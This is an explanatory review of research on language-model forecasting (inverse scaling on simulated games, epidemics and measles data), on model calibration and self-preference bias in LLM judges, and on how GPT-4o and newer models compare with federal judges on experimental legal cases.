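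The continuous ranked probability score, or distribution score for short, evaluates the whole forecast distribution. It is proportional to the average pinball loss over every percentile, and the researchers approximated it from the five percentiles they had. The same score comes from giving a Brier score to the forecast probability of exceeding each possible threshold, then adding up the results. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

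### A simulated game

Some of the forecasts concerned Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players play a new game to turn 60, and a program writes a report of about 300 lines on each civilization's history so far. The game continues only after the models have read the report and made their forecasts, so no model can have memorised the outcome. Nine models also answered questions about turn 60 and made almost no mistakes on those, so they were not simply misreading the report.

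Merrill and colleagues used 55 games and asked models about six quantities at seven points between turn 90 and turn 270. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public tests, and calculated its rank correlation with forecast quality. This correlation is +1 if more capable models always forecast better, −1 if they always forecast worse, and about 0 if capability and forecast quality are unrelated. It was +0.67 at short range and −0.42 at turn 270.

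The long-range result varied across the six quantities. The correlation was −0.46 for a civilization's treasury, which fell more than 40% below its peak in 91% of the games, and +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself.

### Simulated epidemics

To look for the cause, the researchers generated 50 epidemics from a textbook formula. In a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I are infected, the number of new infections each day is

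β × S × I / N

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. At first, nearly everyone can catch it, so S / N is close to 1. If β is 0.3 and a tenth of infected people recover each day, the number infected grows by about 20% a day. A hundred infected people become almost 24,000 in 30 days. Another 30 days at that rate would give 5.6 million, which is impossible in a city of one million. Growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect. In these simulations, an intervention also cut transmission partway through.

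The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, with no label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.57 between capability and forecast quality. The researchers also made series that rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. More capable models did not do worse on these, so a sudden drop alone doesn't produce the effect. When the drop was permanent, they did clearly better, with a correlation of +0.70.

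They did not test cases where growth kept accelerating. High forecasts would have been more accurate there, so the experiment shows how bold extrapolation can hurt accuracy but not how it can help.

Because models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, the researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Each version continued 100 simulated epidemics number by number. At 210 days, post-training had made the loss at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one. Greater size also raised the loss. On straight-line series, post-training never increased the loss that much. Post-training includes several steps, and the comparison doesn't show which of them raised the loss.

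### Measles and other real data

Merrill and colleagues found inverse scaling in real data on COVID-19 (60 national series), house prices (19 American metropolitan areas), hyperinflation (12 episodes), and measles in American states before the vaccine, but not in data on influenza. They had chosen the first three subjects because a collapse or reversal had already happened, so those results show that the effect can occur in real data, but not how often a forecaster would encounter it.

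The measles data are better for that purpose. They cover 1,339 state-seasons (one state for one season) from 1928 to 1962. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Without three models from the French company Mistral, the 16-week correlation shrank to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Those models were below average in capability but forecast measles unusually well.

Even this sample differed from what a health official would face. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up published in November, points out that the measles test left out small outbreaks and used the complete season to start each forecast before the peak. An official in the middle of an outbreak doesn't know whether the peak has passed.

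### How the choice of score reversed the result

More capable models scored better when the researchers turned the same forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions. They used each model's five percentiles to calculate the probability that a quantity would exceed a threshold, then gave that probability a Brier score. For the four game quantities that could fall, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with the distribution score.

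An invented case shows how this can happen. Two models both give a 60% chance of more than 1,000 measles cases, but one puts its 90th percentile at 10,000 and the other at a million. If there are 500 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.36, because the score on that yes-or-no question doesn't depend on how far above 1,000 a forecast goes. Their pinball losses at the 90th percentile are 950 and 99,950.

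For measles at 16 weeks, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from low to high, so the result does not depend on the choice of one convenient threshold. Since the distribution score adds up all the thresholds, the extra loss probably comes mainly from extremely high ones, where a few absurd forecasts can dominate a model's average. Several models had average losses above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models averaged about 400.

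The score that matters depends on the decision. A court needs one probability to rule on whether a shop would have survived without the builder's mistake, but it needs the whole range of possible profits to set damages for lost profits. A model chosen for its record on the first kind of question might do badly on the second. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score that covers extreme outcomes alongside the usual yes-or-no results.

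### When the models knew what they were forecasting

Most of the real series were unlabelled lists of numbers, which gave the models little basis for predicting that an epidemic would peak, so the researchers also tried naming the subject. Naming it reversed the effect for COVID-19, so that more capable models did better. It reduced the effect for house prices and measles and made no difference for hyperinflation.

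The models failed on hyperinflation even though they knew the history. When researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. The other two, both about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, correctly described the boom before the crash.

When Claude Opus 4.6 made a forecast from Brazilian data from 1985 to 1989, it wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It gave that possibility almost no weight and followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Tetlock's hedgehogs also pushed one idea too far, but they were defending theories they had held for years, whereas the model had just written down the alternative.

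The forecasting company FutureSearch describes a related mistake by agents built on the same model. They tended to imagine the most extreme version of an event, explain correctly why it was unlikely, and then assign its low probability to the whole event. One agent considered only the more dramatic possibilities for an event in Venezuela and put the chance of the event at 15%. The question resolved as "yes" after a CIA drone hit an empty dock and hurt nobody.

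Naming COVID-19 may have helped by leading recent models to recall what happened rather than predict it, since they learned from text written after the early waves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that leaked knowledge of outcomes can make tests on past events misleading. Recall can't fully explain the result, though, because the models also knew about the hyperinflations and that knowledge did not help them.

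### Wider ranges and overconfidence

Merrill and colleagues interpret their results as overcommitment, in which capable models detect growth more precisely and then rely on it too much. The Brazilian forecast fits this interpretation well. But an overconfident forecaster usually gives a range that is too narrow, and the more capable models gave wider ranges. In the game, the correlation between capability and the width of the range at turn 270 was +0.73.

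The upper ends of those ranges were also better calibrated in more capable models. On average across all the models, only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile in the long-range game forecasts, and only 21% in the measles forecasts at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90% in both because they set the upper ends higher, although this worsened their average score.

The most common error for measles was forecasting too low, since nearly four in five outcomes exceeded the forecast 90th percentile. The more capable models probably did worse in the smaller number of cases where they forecast far too high. Forecasting far too high is a serious fault in a system that plans hospital beds, but it is not the same as general overconfidence.

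The lower end of the forecasts looks more like ordinary overconfidence. Lee and colleagues reported in June that about half of the treasury outcomes in the later turns fell below the stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. The models gave far too little probability to a collapse. However, across the game quantities that could fall, more capable models were no worse at this than the others. Their forecasts did exceed the eventual outcome by more, and the distribution score penalizes every unit of that excess.

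Naming the disease can help on one measure and hurt on the other. It reduced inverse scaling on the distribution score for measles. But when Lee and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled forecasts of the same series in November, the label raised the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile from 86% to 92%. That share should have been no more than 25%. The label seems to have lowered the forecasts, which would prevent some huge overshoots but worsen the more common error of forecasting too low.

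### More reasoning and newer models

Merrill and colleagues set most models to reason as little as possible in the epidemic, housing and inflation tests. This could have handicapped newer models, which often depend on reasoning before they answer. In the game, however, models used their normal settings, and the long-range correlation was −0.56 among the 11 that reasoned by default, though with so few models that could be chance. The researchers let three of the most capable models reason at length about eight measles seasons, and the models' long-range scores hardly changed. The researchers did not repeat the full measles test this way.

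The models are also no longer the newest. The November study tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the opposite pattern. The correlation between capability and quality, using the distribution score, was +0.59 in the same game and positive at every range. It was +0.75 in a different epidemic simulator.

The shorter range doesn't explain the change, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210, where the November forecasts stopped. The questions had changed more than the range. They no longer covered the size of a treasury, which had produced the strongest inverse scaling. The new epidemic reports also included how the disease spread and how many people lived in the region, so a model could work out that growth had to stop. Lee and colleagues also replayed each situation 1,000 times and scored forecasts against all the results, which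 removes much of the luck in a single outcome but doesn't change what the score rewards.

Newer models may also have become better at these forecasts. Running them on the May questions would help separate any improvement from the effect of changing the questions. Nine of the 24 models had taken part in the first study, so researchers could also check whether those nine ranked differently on the new questions.

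Capability still did not make the forecasts good. In the game, every model did worse than a simple rule that assumed each quantity would change as it had in other games. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had not seen those other games. The epidemic test is fairer because the reports contained everything needed to apply the textbook equations, yet only seven of the 24 models beat those equations.

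The November results also change the lesson about scoring, because this time the distribution score favoured the more capable models. On the game's yes-or-no questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, the correlation with capability was only +0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero.

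## Language models rating their own certainty and their own answers

A forecaster can express doubt about next year's inflation by giving a wide range. A judge deciding whether a builder caused a leak can only say how sure she is, which nobody else can check directly. Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, but the results often disagree.

### Probabilities, percentages and repeated answers

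A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the model has to answer A, B, C or D, researchers can treat the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that answer. They can also show it a finished answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "true".

Users often can't see these probabilities, but they can ask the model how certain it is. The model then gives a percentage or picks a phrase from a list that runs from "very low" to "very high". Users can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of the replies, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 out of 20 replies blame the builder, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computation, and a model that has firmly learned a misconception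 may repeat it in every run. Researchers with access to the network can also train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

To compute calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

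sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It gives another 40 at 65% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

A method for rating certainty can have a low calibration error and still be of little use. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the answer. Its calibration error was only one point. In a lawsuit, such a method would report the same confidence whether the verdict favoured the homeowner or the builder. The researchers also tested ten real methods on 11 language models, and most did poorly at separating answers with different meanings. They did not test the method of counting repeated answers.

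### What size and post-training do to calibration

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were better calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but that post-training made its calibration worse.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same damage in newer models. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on factual multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters.

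| Model | Calibration error before post-training | Calibration error after, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 | 24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6 | 42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10 | 25 |

Post-training raised the models' average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but their average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22. Most of that increase came from post-training itself, and a little came from the chat format. After post-training, the larger model in each of the three families was better calibrated than the smaller one, an advantage it did not consistently have before.

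The result also depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence. For Llama 3.1 70B before post-training, calibration error was about 3 points when they used the probability the model assigned to "true", 17 when they used percentages it stated, and 27 when they used phrases it chose to express confidence.

Size helps much less with long pieces of writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured calibration differently, by comparing a model's uncertainty as it writes with how badly it predicts human text. The two should match, but before post-training the models became too uncertain as their text grew longer. For prose, this error barely shrank with size. At one of the rates of improvement they discuss, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. Post-training lowers the uncertainty, and in the largest models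 it lowered it too far.

### Why training might reward confidence

In one common kind of post-training, a reward model learns from people's preferences and scores the language model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. A language model trained on those scores would learn to sound confident.

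Adam Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they argue that it rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer cost c points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn

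p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of three points, it would pay to answer only when more than 75% sure.

This argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure. It explains less well why the model would call its guess 95% certain, because a test that counts only right answers rewards neither exaggerated nor accurate confidence. Scoring the stated percentages with the Brier score would reward the model for giving percentages that match how often it is right.

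### Accuracy that rises to meet a fixed confidence

Larger models may look better calibrated without being better at recognising their mistakes. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Some questions covered school science, and others came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On both sets, every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100%.

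The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 34% of the science questions right and had a calibration error of 50 points. The largest one tested got 92% right and had an error of 2 points. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the models' confidence, which hardly changed. If so, the good calibration should disappear on harder questions. It did for Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy fell from 89% on school science to 67% on TruthfulQA while its calibration error grew from 7 points to 26.

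A developer can use simple arithmetic to bring a model's stated confidence closer, on average, to its accuracy. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to measure how often each model was right at a given stated confidence, then adjusted the confidence to match. For Gemma 3 1B, which got only about a quarter of the science questions right, this cut the calibration error from 69 points to 3. But the adjustment kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so the model was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

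We can measure that ability by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the 11 models scored between 47% and 66%. Gemma 3 12B scored 51% on this measure in school science, where it was right nine times out of ten. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy, but was almost useless for identifying which verdicts to doubt.

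Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy. They trained probes on easy questions and used them to measure three models' confidence on a hard science and mathematics test. On the whole test, the largest model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 26 points. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 37% correctly and had an error of 46 points.

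They then kept only the questions on which all three models gave the same answer, so that all three were right equally often. On these questions, the larger models tended to be worse calibrated.

This is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The three models came from different companies and differed in more than parameter count, and a probe's reading is not the same as the model's stated confidence. The choice of questions may also have favored the smallest model. An answer that two stronger models share is more likely than usual to be right, so a model that is generally far too confident would look better calibrated on those questions.

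### The same answer from the model or from a user

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each of the six post-trained models a question and one possible answer to it, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. This is a swap test, since only the apparent source changed.

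The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by stated percentages and 27 when measured by phrases. With phrases, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in its "own" answers, but Llama 3.1 70B was only about 3 points more confident. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

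The researchers tried all four options as the answer to each question, including ones the model would never have chosen. Only one option could be right, so the model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

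Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is well founded. A person might reasonably do the same, but here the experimenters had written the answer into the model's reply. They found the same bias in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

This is compatible with sycophancy, because the users in these tests only put forward a possible answer, whereas sycophancy is a response to a user who plainly wants agreement. Both biases could affect the same court. If a clerk asks the model to check its own ruling, it may be overconfident because the ruling is its own. It may also be overconfident if he pastes the ruling into a new conversation and says he agrees with it, because he has shown that he wants agreement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's improved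 calibration, so the clerk would probably do best to present the ruling that way without hinting at what he thinks of it.

### Choosing between its own answer and a rival's

Developers often use language models to judge answers written by other models, and a judge may also have to rate its own answers. Earlier studies found that models tend to pick their own answers and that more capable models do so more often. This could be bias, or more capable models may write better answers.

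In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two with tasks that had known answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual questions and a set of programming exercises. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each solved the tasks, then compared their own answers with those of seven opponents. Each model judged every pair twice, without names and with the order reversed the second time, and could declare a tie. The researchers also counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

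Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two skills ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Better solvers chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When exactly one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time on mathematics and 84% on factual questions.

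The results were worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. For these cases, Chen and colleagues calculated how often the judge still chose its own answer against each of the seven opponents, then averaged the seven shares. In the table, "right verdicts" covers every pair with exactly one right answer.

| Judge | Right verdicts, mathematics | Chose own wrong answer, mathematics | Right verdicts, facts | Chose own wrong answer, facts |
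|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54% | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 60% | 72% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 86% | 78% | 73% |

Qwen2.5-72B was right in 92% of its verdicts on mathematics. When its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases were rare, so they had little effect on its overall accuracy.

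The 86% is an average that counts all seven opponents equally, so it gives a lot of weight to rare events. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the opponents, 53% of the time against GPT-4o, and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five are weak models that rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so their 100% figures probably come from very few problems. If, for example, those five had supplied three problems each, GPT-4o 30 and Mistral-Small 12, the share over all 57 problems would be about 65%. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's right one only 21% of the time.

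The trend with size wasn't universal either. On mathematics, the four Llama models chose their own wrong answers between 30% and 39% of the time, and the two with 70 billion parameters differed little from the two small ones. On factual questions, the rate rose from 30% for the smallest Llama model to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B. The trend was weaker for programming.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern overconfidence, but they measured the models' choices rather than their confidence, so a model that slightly preferred its own wrong answer counted the same as one that was certain of it.

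### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges in these comparisons had to reply with a single letter, which is a hard way to check a page of algebra. Chen and colleagues therefore let five of the models reason step by step before giving a verdict. They also tested versions of the same five models that the company DeepSeek had trained to reason at much greater length. These are the averages for the five:

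| Task | Chose own wrong answer, no reasoning | After short reasoning | After long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Reasoning helped least with facts, perhaps because a model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't work out a date it never learned. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner because the same models judged in both. The long-reasoning versions had different training and judged their own new answers, so they may have faced different errors. Qwen2.5-72B, the source of the 86% figure, was not among the five.

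### Favouritism when there is no answer key

Most things people ask of a model, such as advice on cleaning a showerhead, have no single right answer. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three strong models as the standard for such requests. They took a judge's bias to be 10 percentage points if it chose its own answers 60% of the time and the panel chose them 50% of the time.

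By this measure, larger models were less biased. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters favoured itself by 42 points, and the one with 14 billion by only 2. The measure could miss a stronger tendency in larger models to favour their own wrong answers, because it covers every answer, and most of a large model's answers may deserve to win. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human readers on only 74 of 100 pairs.

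Reasoning models showed no clear advantage in judging their own answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B favoured its own answers by 5 points, compared with 3 for the ordinary version.

Writing style explained part of the favouritism. When Zhi-Yuan Chen's team had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B before post-training fell from 19 points to 7. In a lawsuit, if the homeowner drafts her statement with the same model that the court uses, the court's model may find it more convincing because it is written the way the model writes. Removing her name would not help, but rewriting both sides' statements in one style might.

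Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 newer models on 100 everyday requests. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of answers of about equal quality. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer with how often it picked an arbitrary answer from another model when its own wasn't in the pair. This baseline accounts for judges that often declare a firm winner or change their verdict when the answers are swapped.

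Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Favouring others' answers is also partiality, and it would disadvantage an author who had drafted a statement with Claude.

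Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its bias toward them. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The bias fell by about a third on average in four of the most biased models when they compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria.

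### Whether stronger models only have harder errors left

The finding that capable models defend their mistakes more often may reflect the difficulty of the problems they get wrong. A weak model gets many easy problems wrong, and it may recognise the right answers to these as soon as it sees them. A strong model solves the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on the hardest ones, where a wrong answer looks convincing and the right one is difficult to recognise. Anyone who looks only at errors is therefore comparing the two models on different problems.

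An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two judges each stick with their wrong answers 40% of the time on ordinary problems and 90% of the time on deceptive ones. The weaker judge fails 40 ordinary problems and 10 deceptive ones, and the stronger judge fails 5 ordinary problems and the same 10 deceptive ones.

| Judge | Ordinary errors it sticks with | Deceptive errors it sticks with | Share of all errors |
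|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 16 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 50% |
| Stronger | 2 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 73% |

The stronger judge looks far more stubborn, although it would treat any given problem exactly as the weaker one does. Even if the objection is right, the 73% figure is still true, and a party who loses because of the stronger judge's error does face a judge that is less likely to notice it. But the figure would not show that capability had made the judge more stubborn.

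The size of this effect in the real results is unknown. Wei-Lin Chen's team gave every judge the same problems and opponents, so they could start to measure it using only the problems that all five Qwen models got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B fails fairly few of these problems, so a reliable answer would need a larger, harder set. Even then, the models would have made different mistakes, and a larger model may write a more persuasive wrong solution.

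A second difficulty is that a judge can stick with its own wrong answer without favouritism. Someone who believes 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 56 as wrong whoever wrote it. The judges had usually reached their wrong answers with the same knowledge and habits they then used to compare the two solutions, so they might have chosen the same mistake even if it hadn't been their own.

A better experiment would deal with both problems. Researchers would collect questions that a weaker and a stronger model both get wrong, ideally with the same wrong answer. Each judge would compare the right solution with its own wrong solution and, in a separate conversation, with another model's solution that makes the same mistake. Each judge would also see the other's wrong solution, to allow for differences in how persuasive the solutions are. The researchers would record each judge's confidence as well as its choice.

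If the stronger judge were no more likely than the weaker one to choose the wrong solution to the same question, harder errors would explain the trend. If it chose the wrong solution more often, but did so equally often regardless of who wrote it, greater capability would have made it more stubborn but not partial to itself. It would be showing favouritism only if it preferred its own version of a mistake to someone else's version of the same mistake. The researchers could then check whether that preference was larger in the stronger model.

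## Federal judges and language models deciding the same test cases

Researchers have compared language models with human judges by giving the models the case files from two earlier experiments on American federal judges. Both experiments varied the law and how sympathetic a party was, so they show whether a judge follows the law and whether she ignores sympathy, which shouldn't affect her decision.

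The results are relevant to an old dispute about how judges decide cases. A formalist judge decides by the legal rule alone. Legal realists hold that judges also decide by sympathy, policy and their sense of justice, and some think this makes the law work better.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had aimed his support specifically at those crimes.

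Some judges received an earlier ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. Neither precedent was binding, but judges normally give such rulings some weight.

The researchers also varied the defendant. Ante Horvat was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

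Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
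|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Horvat | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Vuković | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of Vuković's convictions and 56% of Horvat's. The original paper reported a larger gap of 45 percent, but the table uses data that Spamann and Klöhn later corrected because three judges had voted to reverse while giving reasons to uphold. The students treated the two men almost identically, but they upheld 92% of convictions when precedent favoured doing so and 60% when it didn't.

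Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges. They upheld Horvat's conviction more often when precedent was on his side, which is hard to explain under any theory of judging. With only about eight judges in each version, chance probably explains some of this. Nearly all of the judges' apparent sympathy for Horvat comes from the versions where precedent was against him.

A larger study gives better evidence that the precedent mattered little. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. They could barely detect any effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

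The original judges discussed precedent and policy in their explanations and never mentioned the defendant's character, so reading those explanations would not have revealed any of this. Law professors had wrongly predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant.

### Asking GPT-4o to decide like a judge

GPT-4o resembled the students. It upheld 98% of convictions when precedent favoured doing so and 76% when it didn't, and the defendant's character had no clear effect. Its explanations always matched its verdicts. But when Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the verdicts changed.

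Researchers also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the professional judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant.

Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o an essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Its five imaginary judges, each with a different philosophy, decide whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when they told GPT-4o to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent it was already following.

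Only one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, produced a clear sympathy effect. They say this brought GPT-4o closer to the human judges, but it agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of the judges' pattern.

Posner and Saran suspect that models learn formalism from their training text. Judges' published opinions and introductory accounts of the law describe judges as applying rules and rarely mention that sympathy played a part.

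Newer models gave mixed results on the same appeal. Posner and Saran tested six of them, each at two levels of output randomness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect at either level. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant at both levels, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one level.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the signs of sympathy because it worked partly from summaries, whereas some newer models could read the whole file. This seems inconsistent with their description of the experiment. The details about the defendant's character were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which GPT-4o received in full. Only the trial judgment and the precedent were summarized.

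The newer models mostly decided more like the students than like the judges, but they could still differ widely from the students. Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 11 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by an average of 33.

### A car accident and the laws of two states

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed an injured passenger's damages, a question much closer to a judge's ordinary work than a war-crimes appeal. In the test case, Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and a judge put her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her to recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000.

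Half the versions of the case put the court in Wyoming, where the judge follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others put it in South Dakota, where the judge follows a standard, which leaves more to judgment, and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived at the time of the accident.

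They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. This produced eight versions.

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | More sympathetic | Correct law, by design | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
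| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

In one version of the case, a South Dakota court considered an accident in Nebraska involving two friends who lived in Kansas, and Parker was portrayed sympathetically. The standard points to Kansas, so Parker should get $250,000. A judge swayed by sympathy for her would choose Nebraska, which would give her $750,000. Nine of the 11 judges chose Nebraska, but so did eight of the 12 who read the same version with Rodgers portrayed sympathetically instead, so the result doesn't show that sympathy swayed them.

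Across all eight versions, 32 of the 61 judges (52%) applied the law that was correct under the study's design. They chose the capped damages about as often when Parker was the sympathetic party (9 of 31) as when Rodgers was (10 of 30).

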